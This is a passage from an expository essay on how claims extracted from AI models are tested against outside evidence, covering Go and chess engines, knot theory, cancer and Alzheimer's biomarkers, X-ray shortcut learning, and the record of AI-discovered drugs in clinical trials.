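Press and Golubev describe this as tracking "objective move quality", but both sides of the comparison depend on Stockfish's evaluations. They were used to label the positions that determine a motif's score and to determine which continuation was better. The correlation shows that motifs which separate positions Stockfish rates as good from those it rates as bad also help to predict which continuation it rates higher. If Stockfish consistently overvalued having two bishops, a motif that rewarded two bishops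 could do well on both measures.

The 15 titled players provide some outside judgement. They preferred higher-scoring explanations more strongly, at 77.5%, on questions where everyone who answered agreed, though the 95% interval for this smaller group runs from 52.9% to 95.2%. However, they were comparing explanations of why a position was better for one side, so their preferences are evidence about which explanation is more convincing and do not test whether Stockfish evaluated the position correctly.

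The same method works for Go, where KataGo supplies the labels and Fable 5's score rose from 15.9% to 31.4%. One of the motifs GPT-5.5 found compares how many groups each side has in danger, a judgement that a ring can distort. If the motif were right about a ring and KataGo were wrong, the test would count the motif as mistaken. Rerunning the test with a differently built engine would reveal some such problems. Positions with exact solutions would reveal more, but only for simple endings.

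### Finding errors without knowing the answer

People can sometimes see that two answers cannot both be right without knowing which one is wrong. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr use this idea in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) to test models that may know more than their examiners. They found that a chess engine gave opposite evaluations to boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get better and then worse, which is impossible for a record. In a legal test, a model granted a defendant bail only after the researchers added a crime to the defendant's record.

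*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka et al., 2024) extended this approach to forecasting. Suppose a model gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning an election that one of them must win. A trader could sell the model a ticket on each candidate for 60 cents, with each ticket paying a dollar if its candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20, pay out $1 whoever won, and keep 20 cents. This guaranteed profit measures how inconsistent the forecasts are, and researchers can calculate it before the election. In the paper's tests, more consistent forecasters also tended to be more accurate.

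Games allow similar checks. Rotating a Go board should not change who is winning, and a player's prospects should be as good as those after the player's best move. Let $V(s)$ be Black's chance of winning from position $s$ with perfect play, and $s_a$ the position after move $a$. In a game without draws that must eventually end, the true values satisfy

$$V(s) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ or } 0 & \text{if Black has won or lost,} \\ \max_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is Black's turn,} \\ \min_a V(s_a) & \text{if it is White's turn.} \end{cases}$$

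An evaluation that meets these conditions in every position must be correct, because it is right about finished games, and therefore about positions one move from the end, then two moves, and so on. This is essentially how a program builds an endgame table. But Go has about $10^{172}$ possible positions, so researchers can check only a tiny sample of them.

A sample of consistent answers proves much less. An evaluation that gave every position a 50% chance of winning would pass the rotation check and the last two lines of the formula, and would fail only when a game had finished. KataGo's error is harder to catch because its evaluations contain a great deal of knowledge. Suppose its estimated chance of winning stays at 99% for forty moves while its ring is already doomed, then drops to 3% just before the capture. Comparing neighbouring positions would reveal the contradiction at the end,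 but not the error in the forty earlier evaluations, which agree with one another. KataGo averages its move probabilities over rotated boards by default, which can make its answers more consistent without correcting an error that appears in every orientation.

An engine sometimes gives the same answer in two cases that should have different answers. The "gift" attack exploits the superko rule, which forbids a move that would recreate an earlier position. KataGo gives away two stones where the rule prevents it from capturing one back. The developer who commented on *Beyond the Board* changed the version of the superko rule in these positions and found that the network's predictions stayed the same, even though the rule decided the game. The error is only two or three moves deep, so a longer search corrects it more easily than it corrects misjudgements of rings. Someone still had to notice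 first that the rule mattered in these positions.

According to Go Magic, when Wu tried to build an opening guide for 9×9 Go, KataGo kept changing its evaluations and finding refutations of its own moves. He spent a few months training a version on 9×9 positions, including many that it had misjudged. The result was much better, but many side variations still had evaluations of around 70%, whereas a solved position would be a definite win, loss or draw. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most of the main drawn lines have stayed stable since the 2024 edition, while some other variations have changed substantially. Where the two editions disagree strongly, at least one must be badly wrong. The newer edition is probably more accurate, but the disagreement does not show which one is right, and comparing the editions would not reveal a mistake that appears in both.

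## Which concepts read out of scientific models have survived outside tests?

Scientists rarely have a stronger engine to consult, but they can often test a claim without relying on any model. A mathematician can look for a proof, and a doctor can follow patients who were not in the model's training data. Researchers have tested claims from networks in these ways in knot theory, colon cancer and Alzheimer's disease, and similar tests exposed a mistake in networks that read chest X-rays. Not all of these networks were superhuman, and the one for colon cancer predicted survival only moderately well. But the researchers still had to judge claims that no expert already knew to be true or false.

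### A relation between the algebra and geometry of knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians classify knots by their invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent. One invariant, the signature $\sigma$, is a whole number that comes from algebra. Others come from hyperbolic geometry, which gives the space around most knots a definite shape and volume. Nobody knew of a connection between the signature and this geometry.

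Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, trained a small network to predict the signature from about a dozen geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of new knots, against 25% for a simple baseline, and was never wrong by more than 2. To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|\mathcal X|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal X}\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i}\right|,$$

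the average effect of a small change in measurement $i$ on the network's error $L$. Three measurements stood out. They describe a doughnut-shaped surface around the knot, which unrolls into a parallelogram. One side has length $\lambda$, and the other is given by a complex number $\mu$, whose real and imaginary parts are the other two measurements. A new network that received only these three did just as well, so the attribution had not picked out irrelevant inputs.

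The mathematicians then combined the three into a quantity they called the natural slope,

$$\text{slope}(K) = \text{Re}(\lambda/\mu) = \frac{\lambda\,\text{Re}(\mu)}{|\mu|^2},$$

which measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle. The signature is roughly half the slope. For a knot called 12a52, $\lambda = 27.72$ and $\mu = -1.284 + 0.515i$, which gives a slope of −18.6. Half of that is −9.3, and the true signature is −8. A linear model that used only the slope also reached 78% accuracy.

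Their first conjecture was that the gap between the slope and twice the signature is limited by the volume of the space around the knot:

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| < c_1\,\text{vol}(K) + c_2 .$$

This conjecture is false, although several large datasets supported it. To try to disprove it, the team generated about 36,000 knots from repeated braids and found counterexamples among them.

*The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (Davies, Juhász and colleagues, 2021) explains why the bound fails. Adding $q$ full twists to three strands of a knot that run in the same direction changes the slope by about $-9q$ but twice the signature by about $-8q$, so the gap between them grows by about $q$. The volume stays below a fixed limit however many twists are added, so no choice of $c_1$ and $c_2$ can make the bound hold for every knot.

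The corrected version, which they proved for every hyperbolic knot, is

$$|2\sigma(K) - \text{slope}(K)| \le c\,\frac{\text{vol}(K)}{\text{inj}(K)^3}.$$

Here $\text{inj}(K)$ is the injectivity radius, which is small when the space around the knot contains a very short closed path. Heavy twisting creates such paths, so the bound is loosest for the kind of knot that disproved the first conjecture. The proof constructs a fairly simple surface with the knot as its edge. An older theorem gives the signature as half this surface's slope plus a correction, which is small because the surface is simple.

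The proof covers every hyperbolic knot and uses nothing from the network, so neither chance nor model error can explain the result. The proof doesn't show that the network computed the slope, but the theorem would be true even if the network had computed something else.

The false conjecture is a warning because testing more random knots would probably not have exposed it. The same paper contains another conjecture that had not been proved, about calculating Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials from certain very large graphs. Mathematicians use these polynomials to study symmetry. A network's attributions pointed the team to a type of edge they had not expected to matter, which led to a proof that every such graph can be split in at least one way that yields the polynomial. Davies and colleagues also conjectured that every split of this kind works, and they found no exception in about three million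 smaller graphs or more than 130,000 larger ones. This is not a proof, but it is better evidence than they had for the first knot conjecture, because an exact formula has no adjustable constants that could hide a failure.

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2021) accepts the theorems but thinks the network deserves little credit for the one about knots. He divides the knot project into eleven steps and counts only two that use machine learning. He argues that ordinary statistics would probably have been enough, because there were a dozen inputs, three of them relevant, and the relation to find was simple. He does not extend this objection to the graphs, which can have 362,880 nodes.

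A law extracted from an accurate network can also be nonsense. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* describes an experiment in which Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a network on tens of millions of simulated planetary orbits. It predicted the planets' positions very accurately. When they trained it further to give the force of gravity, the implied law was wrong and varied with the part of the data they examined. Someone who did not know the correct law could still have found this problem by checking the implied law for consistency. But a law that stays the same across datasets may still be false, like the first knot conjecture.

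### A tissue feature in colon cancer

In *Interpretable survival prediction for colorectal cancer using deep learning*, Wulczyn, Steiner and colleagues (2021) developed a network using microscope slides from 3,652 patients with stage II or III cancer. The network predicted which patients would die of the disease within five years, with AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 in two other groups from the same Austrian archive. Known risk factors, such as how far the tumour had spread, explained only 18% of the variation in its scores.

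To find out what else the scores reflected, the researchers used a separate network to sort small patches of tissue into 200 clusters by appearance. The clusters explained 73–80% of the variation in the scores. The cluster most strongly linked to high risk showed small groups of abnormal tumour cells next to fat. The amount of this tumour-adipose feature predicted survival almost as well as the scores did, with AUCs of 0.66 and 0.68. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not remove the fat from an image to see whether the score changed. The scores may depend on something that usually accompanies the fat.

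For patients, it matters more whether the feature predicts survival at other hospitals. *Pathologist Validation of a Machine Learning–Derived Feature for Colon Cancer Risk Stratification* (L'Imperio, Wulczyn et al., 2023) tested this on 258 patients from a hospital in Monza, Italy. Two pathologists studied example images and practice cases, then examined slides under a microscope without knowing the patients' outcomes. The table gives hazard ratios, which compare the death rate of each group with that of patients without the feature, after adjustment for cancer stage. A ratio of 2 means twice the death rate.

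| Amount of the feature | Death from any cause (95% interval) | Death from the cancer (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| One area | 0.91 (0.46–1.78) | 0.62 (0.14–2.73) |
| Several areas | 1.00 (0.55–1.84) | 0.79 (0.23–2.74) |
| Widespread | 1.87 (1.23–2.85) | 2.29 (1.09–4.70) |

The prespecified main analysis counted the feature as present if it appeared in several areas or was widespread. The hazard ratio was 1.55 for death from any cause (95% interval 1.07–2.25) and 1.86 for death from the cancer (0.95–3.62). The second result was not statistically significant because its interval includes 1, and it is very uncertain because the records attributed only 36 deaths to the cancer. L'Imperio and colleagues describe the risk as depending on the amount of the feature, but in their table, the risk was higher only when the feature was widespread. The smaller groups have too few patients to tell whether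 there is a threshold or a gradual increase.

In 90% of cases, the pathologists agreed on whether the feature was widespread. Their kappa was 0.69, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People can therefore recognise the feature fairly consistently without the network.

Because the team tested a single feature on new patients, the result is unlikely to be a chance finding among 200 clusters. It also can't depend on a quirk of the Austrian archive's scanner, because the pathologists looked at glass slides from another hospital. However, members of the original team took part, so the study was not a fully independent replication.

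Pathologists in Augsburg had meanwhile noticed something similar without using a network. Their marker, SARIFA, requires tumour cells to touch fat directly, with no inflammation or scar-like tissue in between. *Converging deep learning and human-observed tumor-adipocyte interaction as a biomarker* (Reitsam, Grosser and colleagues, 2024) reports direct contact in 117 of 175 published images of the network's feature (67%). All 25 of the most typical images showed it, and none of 125 comparison images did.

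They then looked at 138 cancers without direct contact. About a third still had the network's feature, tumour cells close to fat, but these patients did not have significantly worse outcomes. The worse outcomes may therefore depend on direct contact, in which case "tumour cells next to fat" was too broad a description of a sound finding. This evidence is weak because only about 45 patients had the feature without contact, too few to rule out a moderate effect.

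The evidence for direct contact is much stronger. *Direct tumour–adipocyte contact / Stroma AReactive Invasion Front Area (TAC/SARIFA)* (Reitsam, Märkl and colleagues, 2026) combined seven groups with 5,932 patients and found a hazard ratio of 1.77 for death from the cancer (95% interval 1.55–2.01). All the studies were retrospective, and the researchers who proposed the marker carried out several of them. *Deep learning‐based H&E‐derived risk scores in colorectal cancer*, which covers more than 4,000 patients, also found that tumours touching fat were more common among those that another network rated high-risk.

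These results support the claim that contact with fat predicts a worse outcome, but they do not show that the contact makes the cancer worse. Contact is rare in early tumours, so it could partly be a sign of how deeply a tumour has grown, although one of the studies found that it predicted worse survival within each of the two deepest categories of tumour. An intervention would provide better evidence of causation. In preclinical models of ovarian cancer, blocking a protein that helps cells use fat reduced the amount of tumour, but nobody has shown that this would help patients with colon cancer.

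### DNA fragments in Alzheimer's disease

*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (2026) reports on a study of Pleiades, Prima Mente's model of human DNA, by the interpretability company Goodfire. A classifier built on Pleiades distinguished people with Alzheimer's from healthy people using fragments of DNA that dying cells release into the blood. Its data came from 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had the disease.

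Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, a chemical change to DNA that affects which genes are active, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely on it. Using probes, they could read both methylation and fragment length from the model's activations. They then used a sparse autoencoder and an attribution method to identify nine features responsible for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.

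To test this idea, the researchers trained a simple logistic regression that didn't use Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates. They then resampled the 81 people 100 times and kept the 11 candidates selected in at least 90 samples. This removes candidates that depend on a few individuals, but it can't remove a bias that affects the whole group, so they tested the regression on 25 people from another study, OPTIMA, and compared it with classifiers based on other information.

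| Information used | AUC in the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Type of cell the DNA came from | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The interval for fragment length excludes 0.5, so the classifier probably does better than guessing in this group. Goodfire also concludes that fragment length carries over to new people better than the other two kinds of information. That conclusion is less certain because the intervals overlap so much. However, all the classifiers were tested on the same 25 people, so comparing their predictions person by person could give a clearer answer.

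The same classifier scored 0.51 on people with Parkinson's disease, about the same as guessing. The signal could be specific to Alzheimer's, but a classifier that had learned how clinics handled the Alzheimer's samples would probably fail on the Parkinson's data too. For example, if the Alzheimer's patients' blood stood longer than healthy people's before processing, blood cells would have more time to break open and release longer pieces of DNA. The difference in fragment length would then have nothing to do with the brain. The second group of 25 makes this less likely, but only if its samples did not share the problem.

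The replication is therefore narrow. One team found a signal in one group and confirmed it in a second, very small group, also from Oxford. In January 2026, Goodfire said that larger studies were under way, and acknowledged that fragment length might reflect a confounder and that experiments would be needed to establish a mechanism. Goodfire's *Life Sciences*, a summary of its work, nevertheless calls the result the first major finding in natural science from reverse-engineering a foundation model. The result is more fairly described as a promising hypothesis until another laboratory finds the same signal in many more people.

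### Other genome and protein models

Goodfire also used a genome model to predict which genetic variants cause disease, and reports leading accuracy on 839,000 variants from ClinVar, a public database where laboratories record their conclusions about them. This result shows how reliably the predictions match the laboratories' conclusions, but doesn't test the explanations that come with the predictions. The laboratories may also have used other computer predictions as part of their evidence, so ClinVar is not a completely independent standard.

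A more demanding test would be to use the explanation to predict the effects of unclassified variants, then introduce those variants into cells to check the predictions. Protein models need similar experiments, since features that match known binding sites show only that a method can recover known biology. Drug researchers have gone further with antibiotics found using explainable models, because they could test the compounds on bacteria.

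### Hospital markers in chest X-rays

The COVID-19 networks described earlier made a model error. Swapping the X-ray markers confirmed that the networks used them, which ruled out an extraction artifact. The tests at new hospitals showed that what the networks had learned did not hold elsewhere.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) argue in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, an early version of the study, that the way researchers had assembled the images created nearly ideal conditions for learning shortcuts. They warn that researchers had collected data in the same way for CT scans and for other diseases.

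Outside data may contain the same shortcuts, so another approach is to look for them before training a diagnostic network. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) uses networks called detectives, each of which responds to one possible shortcut, such as the sharpness of an image. If a detective can tell positive images from negative ones, the dataset contains that shortcut. This test revealed differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists, but neither difference in three collections curated by medical professionals.

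This test requires no knowledge of what COVID-19 looks like on an X-ray, so it could also help where experts don't know what the signal should be. For the Alzheimer's samples, researchers could check whether storage time or laboratory alone separates patients from healthy people. However, someone has to think of each shortcut first. A test for sharpness would not detect that sick patients were positioned differently.

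### Discovered or remembered?

A true claim from a language model isn't a discovery if the model is repeating an idea from a paper in its training data, but the user may believe the idea is new. Mossel (2026), in *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism*, argues that outsiders usually can't tell whether a model has repeated an idea or discovered it. None of the major commercial developers publishes its training data, and even with access, an earlier version of the idea could be hard to find if it was worded differently or written in another language. When asked, a model may report that it searched and found no earlier source, which encourages the user to announce a discovery.

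Mossel proposes that anyone who credits an AI system with a discovery should publish four things:

- the code used to train the model
- the training data, in searchable form
- the model's design and weights
- a full transcript of the prompts and responses.

With the training data, others could look for earlier versions of the idea, and with the transcript, they could see how much of it the scientists had supplied. Scientists can already publish their transcripts, but they depend on developers to release the rest. Mossel names IBM's Granite models as an exception because IBM has released their training data, training procedure and weights.

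The networks for knots, colon cancer and X-rays were trained only on measurements or images, so they could not have learned published ideas from papers. Pleiades was trained on DNA. Researchers could still introduce earlier ideas themselves. Goodfire chose its statistics partly because cancer researchers had linked short fragments to disease, and Davies and colleagues improved their predictions for graphs by using a structure suggested by earlier work. A transcript of prompts would not record such choices, so researchers would have to report them separately.

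A network can also memorize training examples, which makes its accuracy look better than it is if the same examples appear in the test. This overlap is called data leakage. When Davies and colleagues generated random knots, they discarded any whose invariants all matched those of an earlier one, since it was probably the same knot.

Mossel would not consider an AI discovery scientifically valid without all four items. This standard is reasonable, though very demanding, for judging novelty, but it is too strict for judging truth, because a correct proof is correct whether or not the model had seen it before. Prior exposure does matter when researchers treat agreement as evidence. The colon cancer network and the Augsburg pathologists support each other because the network was trained only on slides and patient outcomes. If a language model trained on the pathologists' papers suggested that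 contact with fat was dangerous, its agreement would add no evidence.

Mossel also wants researchers to report failed attempts and to estimate what they could have achieved without AI. Davis's objection to the knot result concerns what could have been done without AI. The same objection applies to AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that found new ways to multiply matrices. Other researchers later showed that standard search methods could find some of them. In both cases, the objection applies whether or not the system had memorized anything.

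When a model's training data are secret, Mossel suggests comparing its answers about older knowledge with its answers about more recent results. Much lower accuracy on the recent results would suggest that the model relies on memory, but only if the newer questions are equally difficult. Researchers can avoid part of this problem by inventing physical laws, as in Chauhan's experiment, because they can then create familiar and unfamiliar versions of the same task.

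## What does the record of AI-driven drug discovery confirm?

Drug developers put a candidate through much the same tests whether a chemist or a neural network proposed it. Few other AI predictions face such demanding outside checks. But each test checks a different claim, and a drug can pass most of them even if the reason for choosing it was wrong.

### From the laboratory to Phase 3

| Test | What researchers do | Claim they are checking |
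|---|---|---|
| Laboratory assay | Add the compound to cells, bacteria or a purified protein | It acts on them |
| Mechanism studies | Alter the supposed target and see whether the drug's effect changes | It acts for the stated reason |
| Animal studies | Treat infected or diseased animals | It works in a living body at a safe dose |
| Phase 1 trial | Give it to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers | People tolerate it |
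| Phase 2 trial | Give it to dozens or hundreds of patients | It shows signs of helping, at a particular dose |
| Phase 3 trial | Compare it with a placebo or the usual treatment in a larger group | It helps patients enough to justify its risks |

Only the mechanism studies directly address why a drug works. Regulators can approve a drug without knowing this, much as the British navy gave sailors lemons long before anyone knew about vitamin C.

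Most candidates fail. Singhera, Overhulse and colleagues (2026), in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, give failure rates for cancer drugs between 2017 and 2025 of 64.7% in Phase 1, 79.2% in Phase 2 and 43.7% in Phase 3. The chance of passing all three is therefore

$$(1-0.647)(1-0.792)(1-0.437) \approx 0.041,$$

or about 4%. The failure rate is highest in Phase 2, where researchers usually get their first good evidence of whether the drug helps anyone.

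A project can also go wrong when researchers choose a target, before there is a drug to test. De, Chakraborty and Banerjee (2026) warn in *Redefining drug discovery* that a molecule associated with a cancer may only be a marker of the disease, whereas a drug needs a target that the tumour depends on. A network trained to recognise the disease could use either. If researchers target the marker, the drug may work as designed without stopping the tumour's growth.

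### Designed proteins that bind their targets

In November 2026, OpenAI reported laboratory tests of proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2, a general-purpose language model. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* describes evidence of binding for all five chosen targets. About one design in nine bound to its target, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026).

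The 11% success rate is good evidence that the model can propose proteins that bind. Such a rate can be very useful because a laboratory can test many designs and discard the failures. But specialised biology models helped supply sequences and choose candidates, so the figure describes the combined system rather than the language model alone.

The 11% success rate is more impressive if a simpler method would do much worse on the same targets. If scrambled versions of the designs bound 1% of the time, the system would have raised the success rate elevenfold. But if they bound 8% of the time, perhaps because the assay also picks up proteins that stick to almost anything, most of the success would have little to do with the designs.

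Binding is also only the first claim in the table. A protein can attach to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells. Binding also doesn't confirm the model's explanation of its design. Suppose the explanation is that a positively charged amino acid at position 40 binds a negatively charged pocket. Researchers could replace that amino acid with a neutral one and measure the binding again. If the protein bound just as tightly, the explanation would be wrong even though the design succeeded.

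### An antibiotic class found through its substructure

In *Discovery of a structural class of antibiotics with explainable deep learning*, Wong, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tested an extracted explanation on real bacteria. They first measured whether each of 39,312 compounds harmed human cells and whether it stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a common cause of infections. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which represent a molecule as atoms joined by bonds, and had the networks score about 12 million more compounds.

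For compounds with high scores for antibiotic activity and low scores for toxicity, the researchers looked for the part of the molecule responsible for the antibiotic score. In outline, the method searches a molecule $G$ for a connected piece $S$ such that

$$f(S) \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad |S| \le N,$$

where $f$ is the predicted antibiotic activity, $\delta$ is a threshold and $N$ is the largest number of atoms allowed. A molecule contains too many pieces to try them all. The program therefore uses Monte Carlo tree search, a relative of the method AlphaZero uses to explore chess moves. It removes bonds or rings from the edge of the molecule and concentrates on the smaller pieces that still score well.

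A piece that satisfies these conditions is enough to make the network predict activity, but this doesn't show that compounds containing the piece tend to kill bacteria. Wong and colleagues tested 283 compounds and found that the active ones were concentrated in the structural classes the method had identified. There would have been no reason to expect this if the pieces were artifacts of the extraction. One class worked against methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA), and two compounds from it reduced MRSA infections in mice.

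Compounds that share one piece often share other features too, so this result doesn't prove that the piece itself causes the effect. Chemists can check more directly by making and testing pairs of molecules that differ only in that piece.

The explanation also didn't reveal how the compounds kill bacteria. The networks had learned only which compounds stopped growth and which harmed human cells, so researchers had to find the mechanism by experiment. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong describes "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the bacterial membrane that bacteria use to produce energy.

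*Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* (2026) presents this work as a major advance over "black-box" discoveries such as halicin, an antibiotic candidate that another network identified in 2020. It says halicin's discovery lacked a mechanistic explanation, and cites the compound's low similarity to known antibiotics (about 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1). But low similarity shows only that halicin was chemically unusual. According to the Broad Institute, halicin appears to work by a mechanism similar to that of the new class, even though nobody had extracted an explanation from its network. Explainability added a guide to which part of the molecule matters, which can help chemists find related compounds.

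### Checking a predicted target

Researchers used AI to predict the mechanism of the antibiotic candidate enterololin, which they had found conventionally by testing 10,747 molecules on a strain of *E. coli* common in people with inflammatory bowel disease. DiffDock, an AI program that predicts how a small molecule fits into a protein, helped them identify what enterololin attacks. MIT Jameel Clinic's *AI is taking on antibiotic resistance* quotes Regina Barzilay, one of DiffDock's developers, as saying that this use of AI is still uncommon.

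The prediction pointed to the Lol system, which carries certain proteins from a bacterium's inner membrane to its outer membrane. *E. coli* cannot survive without this system. *Leveraging the lipoprotein trafficking pathway for the development of novel antimicrobials* (Gartrell, Trigler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most probable position was inside LolE, the part of the system that picks up the proteins.

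To test this prediction, the researchers grew *E. coli* with enterololin until resistant bacteria appeared, then looked for mutations in their DNA. The mutations were mostly in the genes for LolE and LolC, its partner in the same complex. Resistance arose in about one to ten of every 100 million cells, which is typical of antibiotics that act on a single protein. MIT's *AI maps how a new antibiotic targets gut bacteria* reports that they also measured which genes the drug switched on or off, and used the gene-editing tool CRISPR to reduce production of the suspected target. Both results pointed to the same transport system.

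This is strong evidence because the tests used living bacteria and could easily have contradicted the prediction, for example if the resistance mutations had appeared in a different pathway. But the idea may not have come entirely from DiffDock. MIT describes DiffDock's prediction as the lead that guided the experiments, while Gartrell and colleagues describe the docking as a test of an existing hypothesis about the Lol system. The researchers had also used enterololin's chemical substructures as a guide, and earlier screens had found other compounds that block this system.

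The experiments also support the choice of target better than the exact position DiffDock predicted, because mutations in either LolC or LolE would be expected if enterololin bound at any of several positions within the complex. Predictions of exact position should be treated with particular caution. In an evaluation cited by *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* (Stańczak and Niazi, 2026), related AI models that predict the structure of a protein and a drug together largely reproduced arrangements from their training data and did not generalise well to new chemistry. Researchers could confirm enterololin's position by determining the structure of the complex with the drug attached.

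A mutation can also protect bacteria without affecting the place where the drug binds, so it helps to detect binding directly. Another team did this for fendiline, a heart drug that also kills some bacteria. They added a chemical group to it that locks onto nearby proteins when exposed to light, then pulled the drug out of the cells along with whatever it had attached to. They recovered LolF, which performs the functions of LolC and LolE in a different species.

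Researchers know enterololin's target but still can't fully explain which bacteria it can kill. They had described it as specific to one family, the Enterobacteriaceae, when combined with SPR741, a compound that makes the outer membrane easier to penetrate. Adding SPR741 lowered the concentration needed to stop the original *E. coli* strain from 16 micrograms per millilitre to about 0.03. But the combination also had moderate activity against *Serratia marcescens*, which belongs to another family. Gartrell and colleagues suggest that susceptibility depends on how closely a species' Lol proteins resemble those of *E. coli*, not on its family. They add that too little is known about these proteins in other species to explain all the differences in susceptibility.

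### Rentosertib's Phase 2a result

Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the target of its drug rentosertib and to design the molecule. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK and is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a progressive scarring of the lungs. Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report the drug's Phase 2a trial in *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*.

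In a 12-week trial, 71 patients in China were randomly assigned to a placebo or one of three doses of rentosertib, and neither they nor their doctors knew which. The main measure was safety. Between 72% and 83% of patients in each rentosertib group had at least one adverse event, compared with 71% in the placebo group. Liver problems and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

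The encouraging result was for forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 ml (95% interval 10.9 to 185.9) in the 18 patients who took 60 mg once a day, the largest single dose, and fell by an average of 20.3 ml (95% interval from a fall of 116.1 to a rise of 75.6) in the 17 who received the placebo.

The intervals for the two groups do not show how uncertain the difference between them is. Their widths imply standard errors of about 44.6 and 48.9 ml, so an approximate 95% interval for the difference is

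$$98.4-(-20.3) \pm 1.96\sqrt{44.6^2+48.9^2} \approx 119 \pm 130 \text{ ml}.$$

The true difference could therefore plausibly be from a disadvantage of 11 ml to an advantage of about 250 ml. The estimate is also probably somewhat too high, because people have focused on the most successful of three doses. Existing drugs for the disease slow the loss of lung capacity but do not usually reverse it. A real gain would be an important advance, but a small trial can show an apparent gain by chance.

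The researchers also looked for signs of the expected mechanism. Levels of several blood proteins linked to scarring fell as the dose increased. This fits with the drug reducing scarring, but a drug that reduced scarring without involving TNIK could also lower these proteins.

Insilico gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial on September 9, 2026. The company's *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* calls this the first Phase 3 trial of a drug from generative AI, and the lead investigator expects approval to take three to four years if all goes well. A larger trial can show whether the gain in lung capacity is real, but it cannot by itself show that blocking TNIK caused the gain.

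### How REC-994's early signal disappeared

REC-994 had also shown promising signs in a small trial. The company Recursion developed it for cerebral cavernous malformation, a disease in which clusters of abnormal blood vessels form in the brain and can bleed. The idea came from *Strategy for identifying repurposed drugs for the treatment of cerebral cavernous malformation* (Gibson, Zhu and colleagues, 2015). The researchers reduced the activity of a gene linked to the disease in human blood-vessel cells, which changed the cells' appearance. They then used image-analysis software to search about 2,100 known compounds for those that made the cells look normal again. One of these compounds, later named REC-994, roughly halved the number of lesions in mice.

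The compound passed its laboratory and animal tests, and people tolerated it in Phase 1. Recursion then gave 62 patients one of two doses or a placebo for a year. In September 2024, it announced that the trial had met its main goal of safety. Brain scans also suggested that lesions were shrinking at the higher dose, although neither patients nor doctors reported that symptoms had improved. Later figures showed that total lesion volume had fallen in 50% of patients on that dose and 28% of those on the placebo.

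With about 20 patients in each group, the 95% interval for this difference of 22 percentage points runs from roughly −7 to 51, so the scans were compatible with a large benefit or none. Recursion followed patients beyond the first year, but the longer results did not confirm the trend, and the company ended the programme in May 2025.

This failure alone does not show which step went wrong. Cells that look normal may not behave normally, mice may respond differently from people, or the dose may have been too low. The software might have been right about every cell it examined. REC-994 and rentosertib both met a safety goal and showed possible benefits in groups of about 20 patients, so REC-994's history is a good reason to wait for rentosertib's Phase 3 results. It does not make rentosertib more likely to fail for biological reasons, because the two drugs act on different diseases in different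 ways.

### How often do AI-discovered drugs succeed?

In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024), Jayatunga, Ayers and colleagues counted completed trials of drugs from AI companies. The 95% intervals below are exact binomial intervals calculated from their counts.

| Trial phase | Successes | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase 1 | 21 of 24 | 88% | 68–97% |
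| Phase 2 | 4 of 10 | 40% | 12–74% |

Jayatunga and colleagues compare the Phase 1 result with historical success rates of about 40–65%. Even if the true rate for AI drugs were 65%, the chance of 21 or more successes in 24 trials would be about 1.3%, so luck is unlikely to fully explain the result. The Phase 2 result is close to the historical average, but with only ten trials, the true rate could be much higher or lower.

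The Phase 1 drugs were a skewed sample of what AI might propose. Some were repurposed compounds that people had already taken, and many early AI companies worked on targets that other drugs had already acted on safely. A drug of either kind is more likely to pass Phase 1, whether a person or an AI selected it. To measure what AI adds, researchers would need to compare these drugs with conventional ones that were equally new, had similar targets and treated the same diseases.

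The count also depends on what qualifies as success. REC-994 met the main goal of its Phase 2 trial, so someone counting in late 2024 could have recorded a success, but after May 2025 they would probably have recorded a failure. Companies can also stop a drug because they run out of money, or continue with one because they have little else to offer investors.

"AI-discovered" also covers very different contributions. AI chose rentosertib's target and designed the molecule, whereas REC-994 was an existing compound that software picked from a collection. Stańczak and Niazi try to separate these contributions for four cancer targets that were once considered impossible to drug. In all four cases, they credit the decisive work to laboratory science and conventional computation. They also conclude that no drug designed by generative AI for a truly new target of this kind has yet entered clinical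 trials.

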